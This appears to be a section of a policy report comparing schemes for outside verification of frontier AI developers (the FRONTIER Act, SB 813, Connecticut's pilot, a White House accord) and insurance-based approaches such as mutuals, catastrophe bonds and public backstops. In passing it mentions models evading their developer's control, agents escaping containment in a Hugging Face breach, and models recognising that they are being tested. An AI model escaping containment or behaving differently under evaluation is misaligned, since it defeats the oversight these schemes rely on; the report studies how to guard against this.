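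The state decides the outcome it wants and licenses private bodies to verify that developers achieve it. Each developer chooses and pays a licensed verifier. A state might require, for example, that released models give novices no substantial help in making a pathogen. One verifier might check this by timing volunteers on harmless laboratory tasks, with and without the model. Another might have virologists question the model for several weeks. The state would not prescribe either method, but it could withdraw the licence of a verifier that kept passing dangerous models. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, the developer sets its own limit on risk.

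Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. In Hadfield's version, "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which governments license and hold accountable for safety standards. Ball likens his version, "private governance", to the supervision of banks, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in statute soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to stay closer to the technology and competition to keep improving their methods.

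### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed version is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill has three sponsors from each party and was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill solely about catastrophic risk, and it uses nearly the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. To qualify, an incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count.

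The bill would create two outside checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and the precautions were good enough. Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by less than a set amount. The yearly auditor would check whether the model stayed under that limit, and the IVO would judge whether the limit was sensible.

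The IVO would measure the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this is a loose standard. A model that its developer expected to bring $60 billion of benefits could pass despite a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $50 billion. A sensible verifier would not accept that, but the bill contains no method for estimating the benefits or the risk, and developers tend to be optimistic about the benefits.

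The IVO would have much better access than METR has had. The developer would have to provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request, which is closer to the second or third of the four Assurance Levels than to the first. The IVO would also cover models while the developer is using them only internally, a period that product certificates can miss. It would report to the developer and the government simultaneously, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could lead to prison.

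Outside an emergency, the IVO would have much less power. The developer would have fourteen days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Refusing access or failing to respond could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The bill's list of violations does not include rejecting the IVO's advice. Regulations might change this, but as the bill stands a developer could probably receive a failing opinion and release its model anyway. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

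Another weakness is that a model counts as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The official in charge could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power would fall outside the scheme.

A developer that passed would get no protection from lawsuits, but the IVO would be protected even if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection has a practical purpose, because one claim could bankrupt a small testing firm and insurers could not cover the largest losses. But it also means that victims could not recover damages from a verifier that was careless.

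The bill would also override closely related state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If Congress passed it before 2028, the audits Illinois has ordered might never begin.

### California, Connecticut and Virginia

California's SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. Those bodies would check for risks including cybersecurity and nuclear threats, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*.

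Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but a rewritten version passed in August and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury could hear about the audit and still find against the company.

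The law does not require any company to hire an IVO. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, after consulting working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses the market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

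SB 813 does not mention catastrophic risk. Its audits concern the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 is a state law, a frontier developer could hire an IVO to check whether it follows the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. That would be useful, though the developer would still write the framework the IVO checks against.

Connecticut's pilot covers ordinary AI risk. Up to five approved verifiers will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and an outside evaluation will assess whether the scheme works, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026). The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a voluntary safe harbor that rewards users of AI with a legal presumption. A court normally accepts a presumption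 until the other side disproves it, so a pass in Connecticut would probably help more in court than one in California. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the IVO model, Weil reports.

| | Catastrophic risk in scope? | Who picks the verifier? | What does a pass earn? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by definition | The developer, from licensed IVOs | No protection from lawsuits | In committee when last listed, in September |
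| California SB 813 | Not named, but possible through SB 53 | The company, if it wants one | Evidence that a court may weigh | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Not named; covers state AI and privacy law | The company, from up to five approved | A legal presumption | Begins July 2027 |
| Virginia study | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Commission to study the model |

### The White House accord

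The six companies that pledged in December to hire auditors had signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the accord's main subjects.

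The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, Stan reports.

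The outside auditors or evaluators are to assess whether the companies' safeguards work (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). This should include the controls meant to keep models from unexpectedly getting into other systems, which are relevant to loss of control. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so six auditors could each check different things.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. A newly hired auditor could wait for the standards, or it could help write them and later assess its own advice. Desai warns about the second kind of arrangement, in which a firm reviews controls it helped design.

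She also points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She has an interest in the matter, since her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the accreditation and quality reviews she recommends would suit established audit firms. Her point is still sound, because nothing in the accord as she describes it would stop a signatory from hiring its existing certifier, or a firm that had never tested a frontier model.

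None of the accord's commitments are legally enforceable. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an accusation of misleading the public, like the one OpenAI faces in California's lawsuit. The administration can also hurt companies that displease it, as happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the accord includes no such penalty. The White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

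### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Weil's main objection to IVOs is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that relies on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, and developers will find the lenient ones. Competition, which is supposed to make verifiers better, would then make them more lenient.

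When developers choose their own verifiers, unsafe models can pass more easily, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers mistakenly passes an unsafe model one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could try them one after another until it got a pass would succeed about 41% of the time. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder, because the government would already have any failing report. But a developer could still study the verifiers' methods and past reports before hiring one, and the bill doesn't limit how often it may change verifiers.

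Verifiers of frontier AI also have unusually few potential clients. If eight developers had to hire IVOs and four IVOs shared the work equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one over a disputed finding.

California forbids fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to its yearly audits and bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other. IVOs would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. These conflict-of-interest rules would address arrangements close to bribery, but verifiers would still want to be hired again the next year.

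A liability shield gives developers more reason to want a lenient verifier. Under the first version of SB 813, passing would have protected a company from lawsuits. Weil argues that such a shield narrows the company's incentive from reducing risk in any cost-effective way to doing whatever earns the certificate. California's final law largely avoids this problem, but Connecticut's presumption partly reintroduces it.

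### Whether the threat to revoke a licence would work

Proponents reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that grades too easily. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers compete while letting officials remove any whose work "does not hold up in the field". The bill would rely heavily on this threat, because it sets fines for developers but none for verifiers, and it protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

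The bill would require officials to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed from its approved plan, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. They would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified did not meet the standard, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

A bad verifier's record on catastrophes would look much like a good one's. Suppose a careful verifier keeps a developer's yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the first developer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the second has a 90% chance. A regulator that waited for disasters would usually see none under either verifier. It would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, for example by asking whether the biology tests were hard enough or whether a model had recognised that it was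 being tested.

Weil's answer here is strong. Judging such methods takes technical experts who can withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could reliably assemble such experts, he argues, much of the reason for using private verifiers would disappear.

He overstates this somewhat, since checking work usually takes fewer people than doing it. The regulator could repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, or notice that one IVO passed everybody. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, appoint expert panels to advise on licences, and compare an IVO's reports with the serious incidents that developers would have to report within 72 hours. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control, and officials could then have asked OpenAI's verifier why it had missed the weakness. The British and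 American governments also already have some of the expertise, in the bodies that test models before release.

Delegation saves a regulator more work when there are more companies to check. Connecticut could hardly inspect every business that uses AI, so supervising five verifiers would be far easier. But a regulator able to supervise four IVOs in depth would need to be nearly as large as one able to examine eight frontier developers directly. Private verifiers might still hire faster and pay better than an agency could, but Weil's objection is strongest for the companies that create most of the catastrophic risk.

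Revoking a licence would also be awkward if there were only a few IVOs. If one of four lost its licence, its clients would have to find a replacement among three firms that might have no spare staff, and officials who knew this would hesitate to revoke it. The threat of revocation would then worry a large verifier less than a small one.

Some of the conflict of interest would disappear if developers paid for verifiers but did not choose them, as Brundage has suggested for auditors. The FRONTIER Act already provides for fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could add a levy for verification and let officials assign an IVO to each developer for a fixed term. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator, so the system would still depend on whether the regulator could recognise good work. Weil prefers to replace the paid verifier with an insurer that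 would lose money if it were wrong.

### A public requirement that private firms carry out

The FRONTIER Act would make private assurance a legal duty for the largest developers. Private firms would compete for the contracts, but demand would come from federal law rather than the market. The bill needs fines because customer demand alone would not ensure the work is done.

The state schemes are closer to an extension of the market, since California and Connecticut let companies decide whether to be checked and try to make a voluntary check more trustworthy and more useful in court. Insurers might also value such a check. CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs partly because insurers cannot see whether their customers' risk controls exist. Professional bodies are already combining private checks without a state licence. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the accountants'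 association AICPA that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests agents every quarter. Such arrangements could considerably improve ordinary assurance, but they would mostly reach the businesses that use AI.

As written, the FRONTIER Act does well on the first two of the four questions, because it names the most serious hazards and would have someone other than the developer examine evidence about them. It does less well on the third, because a developer would lose money for refusing the check but not necessarily for failing it, and could lose permission to operate a model only in an emergency. SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot give a result some legal value, but neither requires anyone to look for dangerous capabilities. The accord provides for an outside examiner but leaves the consequences to each company's board. None of these schemes had produced a finding by early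 December 2026, so they could not have led a developer to change a model.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, large developers would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. A bank concerned about biological misuse could then compare two developers' reports, and would no longer have to write its own questions and judge the answers alone. A developer whose verifier found its precautions inadequate might lose the sale even if the law still let it release the model.

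## Insurance mandates, mutual insurers and public backstops

An insurer has more reason than a licensed verifier to find out how dangerous a developer's work is, because the insurer has to pay claims if it misjudges the developer, while the verifier collects the same fee either way. But insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout tries to work out when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage, and what kind of law would make that likely for frontier AI.

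### When insurers reduce harm

Trout first asks whether companies in an industry would take enough care without insurance. If lawsuits and competition made them careful enough, insurance would just add moral hazard. It can help only where something distorts their decisions. Companies may be unable to pay the damages they would owe, expect the government to rescue them, copy rivals' safety research instead of doing their own, or have founders who underestimate the danger.

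An insurer can correct some of these distortions. Research on controlling AI agents, for instance, would help every developer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. A single insurer that covered them all could fund the research and recover the cost through fewer claims.

Insurers can charge risky customers more, leave them with part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or reject a claim after gross negligence. Most of this costs money, and insurers spend it mainly on large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. An insurer with ten thousand small customers can't send an engineer to each one, but it would have strong reason to if it had only five customers and would owe $2 billion for a disaster at any of them.

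Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this account. Buying insurance sometimes led companies that polluted often and in small amounts to pollute more. For rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, insurance seems to have reduced the harm. But an insurer of storage tanks can learn from thousands of similar tanks, while an insurer of frontier AI would have only a handful of customers, whose products change several times a year.

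Liability insurers can also reduce their payouts without reducing harm, for example by helping a customer avoid blame. Trout therefore argues that insurance works better under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so helping customers avoid blame saves less money. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts tend to judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered a whole industry could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout recommends an insurer that covers the whole frontier industry, so this is a serious problem for his plan unless lawmakers also change the liability rule.

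He also limits his claims to accidents, because insurers do not cover intentional harm and find it harder to reduce losses that criminals cause. For biological weapons, an insurer could at most press a developer to make its model less useful to an attacker.

### A narrow mandate without captives

Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to buy insurance. Under the law he considers worse, many developers and deployers would each have to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, from almost any insurer. Insurers would compete for customers, charge too little, and wait to learn the right price from claims. If the law allowed it, they would exclude weapons and critical infrastructure failures from cover.

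The largest companies would satisfy such a law through pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. If Google DeepMind caused an accident, Alphabet's captive would pay with Alphabet's money, so no outsider would have had a financial reason to object beforehand.

The law he prefers would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need about $2 billion or more in cover for named catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or failures that spread through widely used agents. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, and pure captives would not qualify.

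Trout doubts that the market would produce this cover on its own. Overconfident founders don't look for it, and a company gains little from insuring against liabilities it could never pay. Insurers don't want to sell it either. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, while cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

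The law would therefore require at least four times as much cover as Trout thinks insurers would provide, and governments would have to close the gap. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they did not, he would threaten to make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. American Nuclear Insurers began in roughly this way. He expects a mutual to charge less, because it returns its surplus to its members, and to spend more on preventing accidents.

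Even at a premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Halving the premium for an exceptionally careful developer would save it about half a day's revenue. A mandate would work mainly through the threat of losing cover, because a frontier developer could legally operate without cover in 2026 but could not do so under a mandate. An insurer could then require a developer to disconnect a research cluster from the internet as a condition of keeping its policy.

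A single insurer might hesitate to use that power. If it had five equal-sized customers, dropping one would cost it a fifth of its premiums. Officials who wanted the developer to keep working would also press the insurer to relent, especially if they thought the company important to national security.

Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in wider use of AI insurance. He argues that insurance for small and medium accidents, the kind AIUC covers, is already developing and that governments would struggle to justify intervening there, so his paper does not simply promote the company's business. But AIUC's staff would be well placed to run or advise a new insurer for catastrophes.

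### Weil's compulsory liability cover

Weil would require developers to insure against harms that private capital could pay for. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess the risk using the kind of specialists a licensed verifier would hire. They could base premiums on training compute, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, a surcharge Weil describes as "a tax on opacity and misalignment".

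Companies won't insure against losses they could never pay. Compulsory insurance solves that problem but leaves the largest catastrophes uncovered. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He says the government would not need to judge which models are safe. That seems right for an accident costing a few billion dollars, but officials overseeing anything larger would still need to understand the technology, and so would a court deciding whether an assessment was false.

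Weil and Trout disagree about competition among insurers. Weil expects it to keep prices accurate, but Trout points out that it can discourage insurers from paying for prevention. If an insurer spends $20 million helping a developer contain its agents, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer developer a lower premium. A monopoly insurer would keep the benefit. Trout has the better argument for rare disasters, because an insurer that charged half the right price might not find out for decades.

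Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the probability and size of the disaster that nearly happened. If a court found that an agent's escape had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, it could order the developer to pay $1 billion. A large developer could pay that, but nobody could pay $1 trillion after a disaster. The probability would be hard to prove, however, and if the developer's lawyers persuaded the court that it was one in a million, the award would fall to $1 million.

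### An insurer that the developers own

In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Kvist of AIUC, proposed a mutual insurer for frontier AI. The paper argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the danger, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers without an expert investigation of what went wrong. With the developers' own money at stake, the mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

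Trout and colleagues trace American mutual insurance to the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire. Members of a mutual pay for one another's losses, so they have a reason to care how careful the others are. Trout reports broad agreement among scholars that mutuals control moral hazard better than insurers with outside shareholders, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals.

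His main precedent is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators saw that one careless company could ruin them all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Membership became a condition of buying insurance from the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the inspections began to affect premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got an operator's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

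A mutual could overcome two obstacles to insuring frontier AI. Commercial insurers do not want to sell this cover, but developers could insure each other. Most of the relevant expertise is inside the developers, which could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lent theirs to their institute.

Five rival AI developers would own the mutual insurer that judged them, and they might agree to go easy on one another. They might also use inspections to slow a competitor down or learn its secrets. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, although Trout thinks a government mandate could shield cooperation on safety. He also says the threat of government action keeps the nuclear institute effective. In late 2026, no American agency had standing power over AI models comparable to a nuclear regulator's power to close a plant.

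The nuclear mutual also pays mainly for damage to its members' own plants, which they would want to avoid anyway, whereas a mutual for frontier AI would mostly compensate third parties. Shipowners' mutual clubs are a closer match because they pay for spills, collisions and injuries to others, but they insure most of the world's merchant fleet. In an AI mutual with only five members, a $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million on average, and a technical flaw common to all five could exhaust the fund. A mutual adds no outside capital unless it buys reinsurance.

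### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Shared residual liability would make every frontier developer pay part of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. Weil compares it to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires the operators of all licensed American reactors to contribute if an accident at any one reactor is large enough. Shared liability would make more money available to compensate victims and give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' precautions.

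That interest may not lead to much action. Congress added the contributions to the nuclear law in 1975, but operators did not form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Trout attributes the delay partly to the fact that operators would owe the money only after an accident. They began to act together after they had experienced a disaster and started paying premiums in advance. A developer would also need access to its rivals' research systems to know what they were doing, and liability alone would not provide that access.

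Sharing a loss also weakens the at-fault company's incentive to prevent it. If five developers split a $10 billion loss equally, the one that caused it pays $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The rule also would not bind foreign developers outside the reach of American law.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors before a disaster. Insurers mostly use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money, say $100 million, in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, much like an insurance premium. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards paying for the harm. Otherwise they would get it back.

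Bonds remove the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt before paying, because the money is already set aside. They also draw on investors with far more capital than the insurance industry. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the danger is so uncertain, they would demand that 2% plus another four to six times as much, or 10% to 14% in total. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. With mandates and growing confidence, cover could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

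The starting amount is at most half of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California. Investors might hesitate because a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also push down AI companies' shares. Some could offset this risk by betting against technology stocks. According to the proposal, a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a warning that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

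The bonds are meant to improve safety through an independent index that would rate each developer's precautions, with better-rated developers paying less. On $100 million of cover, paying 10% instead of 14% would save a developer $4 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. AI Frontiers compares the index to credit ratings, so Weil's warning about credit-rating agencies would also apply if developers chose and paid the raters.

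Deciding when a bond should pay is also difficult. Payment could wait for a court to award damages, which might take years. It could follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. That would be quick, but it would miss an attack in which someone made a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Payment could also begin once AI losses across the industry passed a set total, which avoids disputes over blame but spreads the cost to careful developers.

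### A public backstop

The United States already backs private insurance for nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act and for terrorism through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the terrorism act, the government and the private sector share the cost of very large attacks, up to $100 billion a year. Weil calls that cap a design choice and says Congress could set a different one for AI.

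Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for the extreme cases. His pool would cover the frequent losses that Trout would leave to the ordinary market. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop on the nuclear model but introduce it in stages.

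The limits in this example of layered coverage do not come from any bill. The example assumes five frontier developers of equal size, each able to pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The developer responsible pays the first $0.5 billion, and a mutual pays the next $2 billion, the size of policy Trout suggests. The five developers then split further losses equally until total losses reach $20 billion, and the federal government pays from there up to $100 billion. The developer responsible owes everything above that.

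| Who pays | $5 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer at fault, first $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The mutual, next $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| All five developers equally, next $17.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Federal government, next $80 billion | Nothing | $80 billion |
| The developer at fault, from its remaining assets | Nothing | $46 billion |
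| Nobody, so victims bear the loss | Nothing | $354 billion |

After the $5 billion disaster, victims would receive full compensation without any public money. The developer at fault would pay $1 billion, and the other four would pay $0.5 billion each on top of what they had already paid into the mutual. After the $500 billion disaster, the same developer would be bankrupt, taxpayers would pay $80 billion, and victims would still bear about 71% of the harm. Layers of this size greatly improve compensation for a disaster like a large cyberattack but do rather little for a severe pandemic.

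Public backstops also change what the developer at fault stands to lose. Its bill reaches $4 billion when the loss reaches $20 billion, and stays there until the loss passes $100 billion. Within that range, the developer has no direct financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Without the backstop, it would keep paying until its money ran out. Requiring the developer to repay the government would restore some of the incentive.

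Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for a backstop covering what private insurers can't, with riskier developers paying more, and spend the money on safety. The premium would act as a tax on risk even if no disaster ever happened. But officials would have to set it without any record of losses. Trout says prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help but need considerable work first.

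The comparison should also include help that governments haven't promised. If a disaster threatened a company that officials thought vital to the economy or national security, they would probably step in. Government charity seems to have been limited after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, but the companies responsible still relied on public emergency services at first. If developers already expect a rescue, a backstop that they pay for could make them more careful.

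In Trout's account, the worst arrangement is a compensation fund that charges every company the same rate. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

For years, the federal government has required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should require the same estimates for the most severe AI risks. This would be much cheaper than a backstop.

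Suppose officials asked every insurer what it would owe if criminals used an AI model to shut down the payment systems of thirty banks for a week. Some insurers would discover that policies written for other purposes covered part of the loss, and the combined answers would show whether the industry could pay. Even rough estimates could help, because insurers price dangers they have thought about much better than those they have not. Trout suggests that a mandate could require a similar search for new threats.

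Officials would need such estimates to set the limits of a mandate or a backstop. Estimates alone would not oblige anyone to sell cover or any developer to change a model, and they might even lead insurers to write more exclusions. CSIS makes a related case for a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that pilots and airlines use to report safety problems. It considers the database the cheapest of its recommendations and the one the others depend on.

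### The record of cyber insurance

The strongest evidence against all these plans comes from cyber insurance, the last case in which people expected insurers to make a new technology safer. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and seldom improved their customers' security. An insurer that demanded expensive precautions risked losing the sale to one that asked for less. If insurers could not judge a company's firewalls after twenty years of practice, they may struggle even more to judge an AI model that its own developer doesn't fully understand.

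Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk accurately would be very hard, but he argues that crude prices can still help. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, a developer that deploys its agents twice as widely pays more, even if the insurer can't tell how well it contains them. He thinks competition pushes developers to deploy too much too soon, so he expects these higher premiums to reduce harm. However, crude pricing doesn't reward better containment, and the breach at Hugging Face was a containment failure.

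Insurers can also make cover conditional on particular precautions. Cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. CSIS goes much further than Schwarcz and Wolff and says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. It also says that the market matured without a way to verify customers' controls. The two accounts may be compatible, since an insurer may get customers to buy a security tool and never learn whether they use it properly.

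Conditions of that kind suit precautions that somebody can check with a yes or no. These might include whether a developer sealed a test environment, but would not include whether its biology tests were hard enough.

A better reply is that the two markets would be designed differently. Cyber insurers had many small customers and many competitors, while Trout's mandate would create one specialist insurer with a few very large customers and no rival to undercut it. Even sceptics of insurance as a form of regulation accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. Schwarcz and Wolff's findings are therefore strong evidence against a broad mandate, and against Weil's plan if insurers compete for a developer's business. They are weaker evidence against a single specialist, which would not have to match a laxer rival's terms but would still have to understand the technology.

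Cyber insurance also provides little evidence about catastrophes, because most cyber policies exclude them or have low limits. Insurers had less reason to prevent disasters they did not cover. A mandate that bans those exclusions would change this incentive, but no country has tried one for AI, so its effect is a prediction.

Some critics worry that private regulation would leave governments with less expertise of their own. Trout takes this seriously but points to cases where insurers' work led to stronger public rules. American car insurers, for example, lobbied to make airbags compulsory. An AI insurer might likewise lobby for a compulsory containment standard, though it could as easily lobby to limit its customers' liability.

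### Whether developers would accept liability

Insurance can only transfer costs that the law would otherwise put on the developer. If Congress limited developers' liability to a small sum, a compulsory policy would cover that sum and the insurer would have no reason to care about larger harms. Such a limit would benefit developers, who already cap what they owe business customers by contract.

Some developers may still support a mandate. Weil says a few have expressed openness to well-designed government requirements. Trout thinks an insurance mandate could even raise developers' profits by preventing an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. The cost might also favor the largest companies over smaller rivals if lawmakers did not scale the required cover to a developer's size.

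In his article on Anthropic's November 2026 request for mandatory checks on AI, Sellers wrote that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. A developer can sincerely welcome inspections, which take staff time, and still oppose strict liability, which could cost it tens of billions of dollars. Support for mandatory checks is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept the liability rules these plans depend on.

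### What existed by December 2026

Businesses could buy AI insurance by then, but only in modest amounts. The insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. CSIS reports that China's government had announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable for businesses. These products and policies mainly help companies adopt AI.

Catastrophic insurance for frontier AI developers remained almost entirely at the proposal stage. State laws on frontier AI required disclosure or audits rather than insurance. Weil notes that the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but would need an amendment to require insurance. Congress had designed the existing nuclear and terrorism backstops for dangers other than AI, and the federal pricing exercise that Carpenter wanted to extend concerned terrorism. No public commitment of capital to an AI catastrophe bond or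 a developers' mutual is known, and the proposal for the mutual was about ten weeks old.
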